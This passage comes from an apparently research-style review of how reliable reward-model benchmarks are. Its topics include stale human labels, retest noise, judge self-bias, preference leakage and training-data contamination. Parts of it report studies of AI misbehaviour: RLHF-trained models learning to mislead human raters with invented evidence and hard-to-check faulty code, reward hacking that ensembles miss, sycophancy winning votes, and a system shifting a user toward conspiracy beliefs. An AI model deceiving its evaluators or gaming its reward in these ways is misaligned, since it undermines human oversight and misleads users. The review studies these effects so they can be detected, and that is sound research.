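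A change in taste that has little to do with which model is stronger could easily produce this pattern. If people come to prefer shorter answers, and the stronger model writes the shorter answer about half the time, the gains and losses roughly cancel. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that changes in individual pairs of models can offset each other and so not show up in a pooled share.

The study also used the same two models throughout but collected each vote on new answers to a new prompt, so no pair of answers was judged twice. It can therefore show that people picked the stronger model equally often, but not that anyone would repeat a verdict on a particular pair of answers, which is the kind of verdict a benchmark stores.

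The data end in August 2024. Models have improved a lot since then, and we can't tell from these votes whether standards kept rising at the same pace or relative preferences stayed flat.

### Lasting change and retest noise

Having people judge the same two answers again isn't enough to show that the labels are stale, because people often change their verdicts within days for no lasting reason. They may be tired, read less carefully, or find the choice too close to call. This retest noise would make a benchmark look stale even the day after its release.

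Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, measured how often people change their minds about who should receive a donated kidney. The study had five sessions, about 45 hours apart, over no more than two weeks. In each session, participants saw 60 pairs of hypothetical patients, described by eight features such as years on the waiting list and number of dependents, and chose which patient in each pair should get the kidney. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the patients and their features reordered so that participants would not recognize the repeats. The results cover the 404 people who completed at least three sessions.

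On the repeated pairs, participants departed from their usual choice 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favored the same patient and less consistent when the choice involved more trade-offs.

Two verdicts would disagree more often than these percentages suggest, because either one could depart from the person's usual choice. If each does so independently with probability *e*, they disagree with probability 2e(1 − e), so rates of 6% and 20% correspond to disagreement on about 11% and 32% of repeats. Someone comparing a benchmark's old labels with new ones would see the larger figures.

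The 6% to 20% range combines repeats within a session, often only minutes apart, with repeats across sessions, so it doesn't measure how often moral views change. One could compare the two kinds of repeat, and any extra disagreement across sessions would be a better sign of lasting change.

Keswani and colleagues did find some signs that participants' reasoning changed. They fitted a simple statistical model to each person's choices in each session, and models from sessions further apart agreed slightly less (a rank correlation of −0.12). Some participants came to rely more on the feature that mattered most to them. This might come from careful reflection or from mental fatigue, and the choices alone don't show which. Whether an AI system should follow the earlier or the later preference depends partly on the cause of the change.

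The researchers also trained small neural networks to predict each person's choices. The networks' error rates were 16 points higher for the 153 participants whose verdicts and decision patterns were both unstable than for the 147 who were stable in both respects. For the unstable group, networks trained on one session became less accurate on later choices in three of four tests.

That last result partly follows from the study's design, since the researchers selected the group for decision patterns that shifted between sessions. More convincingly, the error also rose slightly over time for the most stable group in three of the four tests, at least with one of the two types of network. The study covers laypeople making hypothetical medical decisions over a few days, so its rates may not apply to chatbot answers, but it shows that a reward model can lose accuracy as preferences change even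 when the type of question stays the same.

### Retest noise for chatbot answers

In the main experiment of *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two answers to each of their own past ChatGPT queries, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

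They preferred the same answer in 68% of cases. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one answer "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". The remaining verdicts may not all be reversals, because "about the same" was also an option. With 75 pairs, the overall rate has a margin of error of at least 11 points, and the difference between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance. Still, strong preferences are plausibly more stable, which is why the researchers tested their reward model only on those.

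If the other 32% were all random reversals, about one verdict in five would differ from the person's usual preference. A reward model that predicted everyone's usual preferences perfectly would then match only about 80% of single verdicts. A low score on single verdicts is therefore not evidence that they are out of date.

Only disagreement beyond the short-interval rate counts as staleness. Let *n* be the share of verdicts that change within a few days and *D* the share that change over a long period. If a share *s* of preferences has reversed for good, and the noise is the same throughout, then:

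D = n + s(1 − 2n), so s = (D − n) / (1 − 2n)

Suppose 20% of verdicts change within three days and 26% change over two years. Lasting change then adds 6 points of disagreement, and the estimated share of preferences that have reversed, *s*, is 0.06/0.6, or 10%. This is higher than 6% because some people whose preferences have reversed give their old answer by accident. Treating all 26% as stale would greatly exaggerate the problem.

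Noise also makes lasting change harder to detect. If 10% of preferences have reversed and retest noise is 11%, the reversals raise disagreement by about 8 points, and an experimenter needs around 320 pairs at each interval for an 80% chance of detecting the change. With 32% noise, the same reversals raise disagreement by less than 4 points, and the experimenter needs around 2,700 pairs.

Taking the majority verdict of several raters reduces noise in the labels. If five raters share the same underlying preference and each departs from it independently 20% of the time, their majority departs from it only about 6% of the time. Two such majorities disagree on about 11% of pairs, compared with 32% for two single raters.

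### Valid labels on old responses

A label can also remain correct while the pair becomes less useful. *StalePO* (Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in machine translation at Amazon. Human editors had corrected the output of older translation systems, and each preference pair had the corrected translation as the winner and the raw one as the loser. The company's newer model translates better overall than even the corrected versions, but the old corrections are still better in a few respects, such as following the style guide.

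The order within each pair is still right, but both translations are now worse than those the model being trained can produce. The researchers trained a 120-billion-parameter model on these pairs and measured the share of its translations that passed all seven checks by a language-model judge. Standard direct preference optimization did not improve the model. The share changed by −0.4 points for Hindi and −0.2 for Turkish, both within the variation between repeated runs.

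The old pairs still contained useful information. The researchers' method makes both translations in a pair less likely while discouraging the model from drifting away from its own output. It raised the share by 14.9 points for Hindi and 4.6 for Turkish. Professional translators who checked 2,000 Hindi segments found a similar gain of 13.8 points, mostly in style and fluency, with a small loss of accuracy. Developers still cannot assume that a current model should imitate the winning response in an old pair.

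This was a training experiment, so it does not measure how misleading a reward model's benchmark score would be, but the same limitation applies to benchmarks. A reward model could rank every corrected old translation above its uncorrected version and still be unable to choose between two good new ones. Nie and colleagues found more direct evidence that this can happen at Meta, where they measured a drop in accuracy within a month.

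A developer can check whether a benchmark's responses have gone stale by having people compare its winning responses with the current policy's answers to the same prompts. If people usually prefer the policy's answers, the benchmark mainly tests choices between responses that are worse than those the reward model now has to score. A sample of 200 prompts gives a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, which is small enough to reveal a large difference.

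### A benchmark from another field, judged again

*Still Fresh?* (Kuissi, Subrahmanyan and colleagues, 2026), a study of search systems, gives a rough idea of how rankings can hold up when a benchmark's material changes. The search systems had to find documents containing the answers to 203 questions about LangChain, a software toolkit. One version of the test used documentation from October 2024 and the other used documentation from October 2025. Between those dates, the main LangChain collection shrank by two-thirds, and much of the relevant material moved elsewhere.

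Most of the 14 systems scored lower on the newer version by two of the three measures, but their order changed little. Of the 91 pairs of systems, only one swapped places by one measure, 7 by another and 14 by the third.

This supports the weak form of the fixed-reference assumption, that rankings last longer than scores, but only by analogy. The documents changed, but the questions and the facts needed to answer them did not, and the same language model judged relevance in both versions. A change in human taste could favor some reward models over others, whereas reorganizing documentation does not favor particular search systems. The 14 swaps also show that stability can depend on the measure, even within one test.

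### No benchmark has had a proper re-labelling

No one appears to have published a study in which people re-judged a reward model benchmark to find out whether their preferences had changed, so the share of stale labels in RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench, RMB and PPE is unknown. Land and Bikel note that benchmark labels are "rarely revisited after release".

In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, PhD students checked the labels of 50 hard RewardBench items and upheld all but one. This is the closest thing to a human re-labelling. Outdated labels should be more common among hard items than average, so the result makes widespread staleness in RewardBench less likely as of 2025. But the raters were all specialists in language technology, nobody measured how consistently they would give the same labels if asked again, and the result is weak evidence about benchmarks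 that depend more on taste.

The larger audits used language models, which cannot show what people now prefer. Land and Bikel's method also cannot distinguish a label that was always wrong from one that has become wrong, because stronger models would reject both. People repairing labels could sensibly start with the flagged items, but these are a poor sample for estimating how many labels are stale, because the method selected them for looking wrong.

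Their audit also shows that labels can be older than the benchmark that contains them. Developers often build new benchmarks from existing ones and copy the labels without rechecking them. RewardBench, for example, took its Chat pairs from two earlier test sets, AlpacaEval and MT-Bench. Anyone who wants to know a label's age has to trace it to its original source.

A proper test would separate old labels from old responses. Suppose a reward model gets these scores:

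| | Original labels | Labels collected today |
|---|---|---|
| Original responses | 80% | 76% |
| Current policy's responses to the same prompts | – | 65% |

The 4-point drop in the first row comes from the labels, since the responses are the same. Today's raters judged both sets of responses, so the further 11-point drop comes from the responses. Retest noise should not lower the average score in the first row if both sets of labels come from the same number of raters and follow the same rules for discarding close or disputed pairs. If the original researchers kept only pairs on which several raters agreed and the new researchers keep every pair, the score will drop even if nobody's preferences have changed.

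To estimate the share of stale labels, the experimenter also needs to know how much raters would disagree if preferences hadn't changed. Two separate groups can provide this baseline by judging the old pairs today, with the same instructions as the original raters and without seeing the old labels. Measuring how often the same person changes a verdict is not enough, because the new raters will usually be different people from the original ones. If the old labels differ from each new group's labels more often than the new groups' labels differ from each other, preferences have probably changed, as long as the original raters came from a similar population.

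Stale labels are hard to detect from single votes. Suppose 70% of people used to prefer response A to response B, but only 40% do now. The majority has reversed, yet an old vote and a new vote disagree only 54% of the time, compared with 48% for two new votes. Detecting 10% lasting change under the noisier conditions above takes about 2,700 pairs, or roughly a sixth of the human votes in PPE.

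## Checking whether labels and gold models favour related models

Even a new label can favour one of the reward models under test. A language model related to that reward model may have written the responses, chosen the label or supplied training data, or a related reward model may be the gold model. The ranking becomes unreliable when one candidate is more closely related than the others to the models used in the reference.

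### Reward models and their base models

Malik and colleagues tested whether a reward model favors text from the language model it was built on. They took 977 chat prompts, collected responses from eight models, and scored them with reward models built on Tulu, Llama and Qwen. Reward models use different scales, so the researchers ranked the eight responses to each prompt by score and averaged the ranks.

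The eight models were not equally good, but the comparison is still valid because every reward model scored the same responses. If Qwen wrote the best answers, all three groups of reward models should rank them highly, so only a difference between the groups suggests that they favour related models. Each group did rank its own base model's responses (or, for Tulu, those of its lineage) higher than the other groups did. Malik and colleagues call the effect slight but statistically significant.

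Qwen-based reward models still rated Qwen's responses higher than other reward models did when all were trained on the same preference data. The training data also had an effect. Tulu's preference data includes responses by a Tulu model, and reward models trained on it favored Tulu's responses more. The test can't show whether Qwen-based reward models overrate Qwen's responses relative to human judgment or the others underrate them.

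The effect of this bias on a benchmark depends on which model wrote the correct responses. Suppose the bias changes a Qwen-based reward model's choice in 5 close pairs out of every 100, each time in favour of Qwen's response. If Qwen wrote the correct response in all 100 pairs, the reward model gains 5 points. If Qwen wrote the correct response in half the pairs and the incorrect one in the rest, the gains and losses roughly cancel.

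This is why Malik and colleagues drew the responses in RewardBench 2 from 20 models. The pool is less varied than 20 unrelated models would be, because four of the eight models used for Focus, and four of the nine used for Factuality, are Llama 3.1 models or Tulu models built on them. A large pool can also be unbalanced, so a user of the benchmark should count how often each family wrote the correct response and how often an incorrect one. Precise Instruction Following largely avoids the problem because all four responses to a prompt come from the same model.

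### Separating a judge's bias from real quality

Language models also label preference data, as GPT-4 Turbo did for all of RMB. A judge that often picks its own responses may be biased, or it may write better ones. Telling which is true requires an independent measure of quality.

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human ratings. Nine language models answered 596 prompts, three people rated each answer on six qualities such as completeness and factual correctness, and the same nine models rated the answers too. The researchers then fitted this formula:

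Judge's score = β × human score + γ (if the judge wrote the response) + λ (if another model in its family wrote it) + constants

The constants account for how lenient the judge is overall and which quality it is rating. Suppose β is 0.8, γ is 0.25 and the constants are zero. If people rate a response from the judge and one from an unrelated model at 0.5 each, the judge gives its own response 0.65 and the other 0.40. People saw no difference in quality, so the extra 0.25 is self-bias.

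The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had positive self-bias. Two older Claude models had almost none, and Llama 3 8B rated its own responses more harshly than others'. GPT and Claude judges also overrated other models in their families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. The effects were small. Self-bias between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o amounted to a score difference of about 0.02, but most average scores lay between 0.90 and 1.0, so a difference that size could change the order of two good models.

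If the human ratings are noisy, the formula behind these estimates corrects too little for quality, and part of a strong model's real advantage is counted as self-bias. This is a concern here because the raters' agreement, corrected for chance, averaged only 0.28 on a scale where 1 is perfect. However, the results held up when ratings from other language models replaced the human ratings.

*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler measure, the win rate a judge gives its own responses minus the win rate they get from a panel of three unrelated models. Qwen2.5-72B gave itself a win rate of 52.3% against Llama 3.1 70B, while Llama put Qwen's at 50.0%. The panel put it at 54.5%, so Qwen had if anything underrated its own responses, even though the gap between its figure and Llama's looks like mild self-bias.

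By this measure, bias fell with model size, from 41.7 points for a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters to 2.1 points for one with 14 billion. With 500 prompts, a gap of 2 points is probably within sampling error. Part of the bias comes from style. When another model rewrote all the responses in one style, the bias of a small Llama model fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points.

### Evidence against a general self-preference

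In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (October 2026), Żatuchin reanalyzed an experiment published by Laurito and colleagues in 2025. Five language models each wrote descriptions of products, research papers and films. The same models then chose between each of these descriptions and a human-written one. If models favor their own writing, a model should pick its own descriptions more often than the other four models' general popularity and its own general habits would predict.

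Over 21,828 choices, this extra preference was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The experiment had a 97% chance of detecting an effect of 5 points but could easily have missed one of 3 points or less. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands and declares this as a competing interest. However, the data are public and the calculation is easy to repeat.

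All five models strongly preferred machine-written text, choosing GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose them only 36% of the time. Replacing a judge with one from another family would not correct this bias. If all the candidate reward models share it, a machine-labelled benchmark may still rank them correctly, but it will overstate how well they agree with people.

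The two sets of results can both hold, because some judges could have a bias of a few points even if five older models show no detectable bias on average, especially when the alternative is always human text. Żatuchin also cites two 2026 studies that excluded judges' own responses and still found judges favoring responses from their own model family by 3 to 12 points. On present evidence, evaluators should measure self-bias for the particular judge they use and take family-bias at least as seriously.

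According to Żatuchin's review, a 2025 study found that strong judges prefer their own answers on tasks with checkable solutions mostly because those answers are right. When the correct answers are known, one can separate this justified preference from bias by counting only the judge's mistakes. Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs in which its own answer is right and a rival's is wrong, and 100 in which the reverse is true. If it makes 10 mistakes in the first set and 25 in the second, it has a bias of 15 percentage points towards its own answers, regardless of how good they are in general.

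The extra mistakes may not be favoritism, since a model that has learned something false will both write it and judge it correct. Either way, a reward model scores higher on the benchmark if it makes the same error than if it gets the fact right.

### Preference leakage

A candidate model can also pick up a judge's preferences from its training data. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained separate copies of a smaller "student" model on each set of answers, then had the same three models judge the students against each other.

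For each student, the leakage score compares its win rate according to its own teacher with the average of its win rates according to both teachers. If a student wins 60% of comparisons according to its own teacher and 40% according to the other, the average is 50%, and 60% is 20% higher than 50%. The leakage score is the mean of this percentage excess for the two students.

With a Mistral student, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini and 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, but about zero for GPT-4o and Llama. For evenly matched students, 23.6% means that one teacher gives its own student about 62% of the wins and the other teacher gives it 38%. The effect depends on how close the judge is to the model that wrote the training data:

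| Relation between judge and data writer | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer was itself trained on the judge's output | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

When asked whether they recognized their students' responses, the judges did no better than guessing, but a small classifier trained for the purpose could tell the three students' responses apart 82% of the time.

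These students were chat models that learned to imitate a teacher's text. Most reward models learn from labels instead, which seems to cause less leakage. When the teachers only chose between existing responses and the students learned from those choices, the score fell to 5.2%. The effect on a real leaderboard was also modest. Vicuna models, which Li and colleagues treat as students of GPT-4, ranked 1.33 places higher on average on a leaderboard judged by GPT-4 than on Chatbot Arena.

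RewardBench 2's Factuality scores may favour reward models trained on GPT-4o's labels. GPT-4o labelled the Tulu preference data and helped label the benchmark's Factuality domain. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from five smaller base models, using either the Tulu data or the Skywork data, most of which another reward model had labelled. For all five, training on the Tulu data gave a Factuality score 8.5 to 12.9 points higher.

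This could be leakage, or the Tulu data could simply teach factual accuracy better. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to agree with every Factuality label, which limits GPT-4o's influence. In Safety, where GPT-4o also applied the labelling rules, the Skywork data did better on all five. People could settle the question by checking the Factuality items on which the two groups of reward models disagree.

### Test material in the training data

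A more direct problem is overlap between training data and the test. Lambert reported in *MagPie RewardBench Contamination* (2024) that some of the top reward models on RewardBench had trained on prompts from the benchmark. These models had used the set of about 80,000 preference pairs that Liu, Zeng and colleagues describe in *Skywork-Reward* (2024).

The overlap was apparently an accident. About a third of the pairs came from Magpie Ultra, a dataset made by giving Llama 3.1 405B an empty chat and having it write both the user's question and the answer. Some of the questions it produced were RewardBench prompts. Lambert's best guess was that Meta had trained Llama on them. Developers can therefore contaminate their data without using the benchmark themselves.

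The Skywork developers removed about 5,000 overlapping pairs and retrained their reward models, whose RewardBench scores rose slightly. This overlap therefore probably did little to inflate the original scores. The leaked prompts came with new responses and new labels, which would help a reward model much less than the benchmark's own answers.

Developers usually look for overlap by searching for shared runs of words. Wang (2025), in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, points out that this misses paraphrased prompts and multiple-choice questions with reordered options. When the training data is secret, outsiders cannot search it.

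Wang instead changed a detail of the test that should not matter. JudgeBench, another benchmark of response pairs, includes 154 multiple-choice items whose prompts tell the model to repeat its answer letter five times, as in "KKKKK". Wang deleted this instruction and the repeated letters, kept the answers themselves, and rescored five Skywork reward models. Four lost between 4.6 and 5.9 points. The fifth, trained on the largest dataset, fell 13.6 points, from 80.5% to 66.9%, and scored below another Skywork model trained on less data.

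That suggests the fifth model had learned something specific to the benchmark's format, though the evidence is limited because the test used only 154 items and one alteration. The sibling, which leads RewardBench 2 in Malik and colleagues' results, lost only 4.6 points, so this test gives no special reason to suspect it. Anyone can run a similar test on a benchmark with a removable quirk, provided they compare the model's drop in score with the drops of other reward models.

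Developers can also gain an advantage without overlap by training on data from the same source as the test. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) estimates that Google and OpenAI received 19.2% and 20.4% of all Chatbot Arena data, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. Even limited extra training on Arena data brought relative gains of up to 112% on ArenaHard, a test set drawn from Arena prompts.

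The human votes in PPE come from the Arena website. A company with a large store of Arena data could train a reward model on similar prompts and votes from similar people, and the model would probably do well on PPE. This advantage is fair if the company's product is for people like Arena's visitors. For other users, the PPE score would overstate how good the model is compared with rivals that lacked the data.

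### Errors that gold and proxy share

As in the experiments of Gao and colleagues and of Wen and colleagues, gold and proxy reward models often come from one family and may share errors. Splitting each score into parts shows why the experiment cannot detect them:

Proxy score = quality + shared error + proxy's own error

Gold score = quality + shared error + gold's own error

Researchers detect overoptimization from the gap between the two scores, and the shared error cancels out of that gap.

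Shared errors also limit how much ensembles help. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that an ensemble of unbiased reward models reduces reward hacking, in which a policy exploits flaws in the reward, but not when the models share mistakes. Averaging five models divides the variance of their independent errors by five but does not reduce their shared error. If half of each model's error variance is shared, the average of five models still has 60% of the error variance of a single model, and adding more models cannot bring it below 50%.

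The ensembles of Coste and colleagues eliminated best-of-n overoptimization, as measured by a gold reward model. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) instead used human-labelled preference data, and examined ensembles whose members differed in pretraining and others whose members differed only in fine-tuning. It found several real reward hacks that neither kind prevented. Both results can be right, because an ensemble may remove the errors that a gold model can expose but keep those that the gold model shares.

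Evaluators can look for shared errors by training two proxies on the same gold labels, one from the gold model's family and one from another, and testing both on pairs with reliable human labels. Suppose the gold model is wrong on 100 of 400 pairs and the two proxies are about equally accurate overall. If the related proxy is wrong on 70 of those 100 pairs and the unrelated one on only 50, the family connection probably explains the difference. The unrelated proxy is needed as a baseline because any proxy will normally share some errors with the gold model, both because it is trained on the gold model's wrong labels and because some pairs are hard for every model.

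### Leaving the relatives out

All of this suggests a check that needs no new labels, only a record of where the old ones came from:

1. List each candidate's relatives: its base model, other models in that family, and any model that wrote or labelled its training data.
2. Mark each benchmark item with the models that wrote its responses and decided its label.
3. Remove every item that involves a relative of any candidate, and score all the candidates on the rest.

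An evaluation should remove the same items for every candidate. If it removes only the items from each candidate's own related models, the candidates are scored on different sets, and one set may be easier than another.

The numbers in this table are invented for illustration. Reward model A is related to language model X, B is related to language model Y, and C is related to neither.

| Items | Number | A | B | C |
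|---|---|---|---|---|
| X wrote a response or decided the label | 400 | 85% | 75% | 76% |
| Y wrote a response or decided the label | 100 | 75% | 82% | 75% |
| Neither was involved | 500 | 75% | 78% | 76% |
| **All items** | **1,000** | **79.0%** | **77.2%** | **75.9%** |

A is first on the full benchmark and last on the 500 neutral items. B's 3-point lead over A on the neutral items doesn't prove that B is better, because the margin of error is about 4 points if A and B give different verdicts on about a fifth of the items. But A leads B by 10 points on X's items, and the 13-point difference between the two results is well outside its own margin of error of about 6 points. The developer should stop relying on A's overall lead and treat the two as unranked.

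A's advantage on X's items could still reflect real ability. If X wrote most of the mathematics responses and A is good at mathematics, removing X's items hides that strength. To check, the developer can compare the candidates within each subject, or have people judge the X items on which A and B disagree. If people mostly agree with A, the developer should restore the items.

The check can exclude much of a benchmark. GPT-4o helped label 925 of the 1,865 prompts in RewardBench 2, so a comparison that includes a relative of GPT-4o loses about half of them, and checking who wrote the responses could exclude more. GPT-4 Turbo decided every label in RMB, so no prompts would remain there, and the developer would need a different judge.

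When a panel of judges decides the labels, the check only requires removing the related judge, and the items can stay. Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2026) did this in *CAREBench*, a test of how language models respond to child-safety risks. The three judges, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, are also among the seven models tested, and Opus carries 70% of the weight. Removing Opus barely changed the ranking of the models.

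The individual judges were still lenient towards their own families. After adjusting for how strict each judge was and how often each model failed, the odds of an "unacceptable" verdict were about 30% lower when judge and model were related. This would lower a 30% failure rate to about 23%. This bias cannot explain the gap between the best model's 2.3% and the worst one's 58.0%, but it could easily reorder models a few points apart. Dropping Opus also tests only the advantage of the Claude models, because GPT-5.4 stayed on the panel and still judged GPT responses. A complete check would drop each family's judges in turn.

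When a company doesn't disclose a reward model's training data, the model may be related to others that nobody outside the company can identify. It is safer to compare such reward models on labels from people or programs.

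## Checking whether the models influenced the human raters

AI models can influence a benchmark's labels even when every vote comes from a human, because raters use AI assistants too. Raters may come to like an assistant's style after using it for months, or its answers may persuade them of false claims. A reward model that agrees with these raters then scores higher for matching preferences or false beliefs they got from the assistant.

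A model's influence on human raters is harder to detect than bias in a machine judge. Evaluators can look up which model decided a label, but they usually have no record of what shaped a person's judgment. Experiments with a gold reward model don't help either, because the policy can exploit the gold model's mistakes, but nothing the policy wrote earlier changes how the gold model scores a response.

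### What influence means for an evaluation

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe a person's judgment at any moment by a state θ, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, and an AI system's actions can move the person from one θ to another.

In the main example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can expose a user, Bob, to conspiracy theories. Bob values the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who values each further exposure at +100. If the system is trained to maximize Bob's reward as he judges it at each step, three exposures are worth −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so it learns to convert him. If Bob judges only at the end, a single exposure is enough to make converting him worthwhile. Carroll and colleagues argue that standard RLHF resembles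 this second case, because raters judge a response after reading it.

The example shows that a newer label isn't always better. Bob's label depends on whether he gives it before or after the exposure. His original view returns if the system stops exposing him, but while the exposure continues, asking him again will only produce the later label.

By their definition, a policy influences people if their θ develops differently than it would have if the system had done nothing, so an evaluator needs a comparison group as well as the exposed raters. People who use no assistant would be ideal, but they may be unusual in other ways. Users of a rival assistant are easier to find, but comparing them with the exposed raters shows only how the two assistants' effects differ. If both assistants teach their users to like bullet points, the comparison won't reveal that influence.

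Because θ covers both beliefs and tastes, the definition also groups together effects that need different remedies. A rater who was misled would change their verdict after learning the facts, and one who was swayed by how the question was asked would change it if the question were asked differently. If the verdict stays the same in both cases but differs from what the rater used to prefer, the rater's taste has probably changed.

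### Answers that mislead raters

The best evidence of misled raters comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), in which Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO. People judged answers from before and after the training without being told which was which. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and raters had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, the model wrote a program, which raters had ten minutes to test. Both tasks have known correct answers.

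| Task and training reward | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers that raters accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on judgments of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, passing the two simplest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Raters' overall approval rose by 6.0, 9.4 and 14.3 points respectively, while the share of correct answers hardly changed. After training, the raters in the first row were wrong more than half the time.

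The trained models made their wrong answers harder to catch. On the reading task, they invented more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less. On the programming task, their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the raters wrote, whereas faulty programs from before training typically failed the first test. The raters spent slightly longer on the programs from after training (558 seconds on average, compared with 540), so they were not being careless.

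This can give a worse reward model the higher score. Suppose a reward model recognizes every wrong answer. On the wrong answers in the second row, it would agree with the raters 53% of the time before the policy's training and 30% afterwards. An evaluator who treated the raters as ground truth would conclude that the reward model had got worse. A reward model fooled by the same arguments as the raters would score much higher.

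The models were small by today's standards, and raters with more time or expertise might have caught more errors. When Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained on actual correctness instead, the models misled people far less often, so the flawed reward probably caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself. An evaluator can run the same check on any task with known answers by comparing the share of wrong answers that raters accept from the starting policy and from later versions. If that share rises, the newer votes are less reliable than the older ones.

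A policy can also win votes without making false claims, because accuracy affects votes less than one might expect. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) estimates that a user with average tastes picks a response with a perfect accuracy score over a similar one scored 7 only 57% of the time. In *PRISM-X* (2026), people were somewhat more likely to rank a response best if it was more sycophantic (odds ratio 1.18). These votes may reflect what people enjoy reading, so correcting factual errors might not change them.

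### Verdicts that depend on how people are asked

People can also give different judgments even when the answers and their goals stay the same. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, taught participants a delivery game with fixed points for each move, each coin and reaching the destination, then asked them to choose between pairs of short routes. Participants could judge a route by the points it had collected so far or by how far its moves departed from the best possible play. A route that collects a coin but heads away from the destination may do well by the first standard and badly by the second.

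When the screen showed one of these two figures next to each route, participants' choices moved towards that standard, although nobody told them to use it. Training people to calculate one of the figures also moved their choices towards the matching standard. Changing only the wording of the question worked less consistently, with significant effects for some standards and versions of the game but not others.

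The points never changed, so the shift came from how people applied the same goals when judging. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues want to use such methods to collect better training data. The result gives evaluators a reason to keep the screen and the question identical when comparing groups of raters. The effect may be smaller for single chatbot answers, where there is no unfinished route to judge.

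Raters' beliefs about the AI system also affect their preferences. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, showed one group a video of a self-driving car obeying traffic laws, a second group a video of it crashing into obstacles, and a third group no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, each with a faster drive and a more cautious one, all of them legal. People who had seen the crash favored caution more than those who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). If one person were picked at random from each of these two groups, the one who had seen the crash would be the more cautious about two times in three.

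The evidence is not strong. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video, and the analysis used only answers that participants were extremely confident about, from 138 of the original 259 people. But the mechanism is plausible for chatbots. Someone who has spent months watching an assistant invent citations may distrust any answer written in its style, even if they want the same things from an answer as everyone else.

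Asking raters to confirm or explain their verdicts is a poor safeguard. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose between pairs of AI responses and then explain some of their choices. In 200 cases, the explanation page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had selected. In 91% of these cases they did not object, an effect psychologists call choice blindness, and some praised the response they had just rejected.

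The swap came after the vote, so the experiment does not show that the votes were wrong or that a model could change them. The 91% may overstate how many people were fooled. An explanation counted as detection only if it explicitly mentioned the switch, and 40% of participants showed some awareness of it during or after the task. Researchers should therefore have people judge the pair again without showing them their earlier choice.

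Language models are not a safe replacement for human raters. When Wu told models that the response they had rejected was much better and asked them to reconsider, the median model switched its choice 91.4% of the time.

### Lasting changes of taste

The remaining possibility is that using an assistant changes what people like. No one appears to have published a study in which users of rival assistants judged the same answers without knowing their source, so the size of this effect on preference labels is unknown. The closest evidence comes from experiments that assigned people to different kinds of AI system, or to either an AI system or a human.

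In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of a Llama model that ranged from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. Participants talked with their version every weekday for four weeks. In the first session, they rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people had tired of the warm versions and grown to like the cold ones. Helpfulness ratings did not differ between warm and cold versions at any point in the month.

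So repeated use can change how appealing people find a style, and it doesn't always make them prefer what they are used to. Votes based on first impressions would overstate how much people like warmth in the long run. But each participant rated only their own version, in a new conversation each time, so the results cannot show whether anyone would now choose differently between two stored answers.

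Ratings can also rise because people keep using a system. In *Tailored to you* (2026), participants in every experimental group rated their chatbot as more competent and useful over successive sessions. Without a comparison group, researchers could easily credit that rise to the feature they were testing.

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, measured choices instead of ratings. They randomly assigned people to discuss an emotional experience with a chatbot or a human stranger for five minutes. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who talked to the chatbot said they would choose an AI for the next such conversation, compared with 45.5% of those who talked to a person.

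This large difference might have faded within a day, so Shi and colleagues also studied 981 people who talked with ChatGPT daily for 28 days. The share who would choose AI to discuss personal issues rose by 11.6 points among those assigned personal topics and fell by 1.2 points among those assigned impersonal ones. This is good evidence that using AI can change which source of help people say they want. Neither experiment tested whether using one assistant makes its answers more attractive than a rival's.

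### How the mix of raters can reverse a ranking

Even a moderate difference between groups of users could matter. Suppose assistant A's answers beat assistant B's in 58% of comparisons judged by A's own users, but in only 47% of those judged by B's users. (These numbers are invented.) If 80% of the raters use A and the rest use B, A's overall win rate is:

0.8 × 58% + 0.2 × 47% = 55.8%

If only 20% of the raters use A, the same calculation gives 49.2%, and B is ahead, even though the answers and each group's tastes are unchanged. A leads whenever its users make up more than about 27% of the raters.

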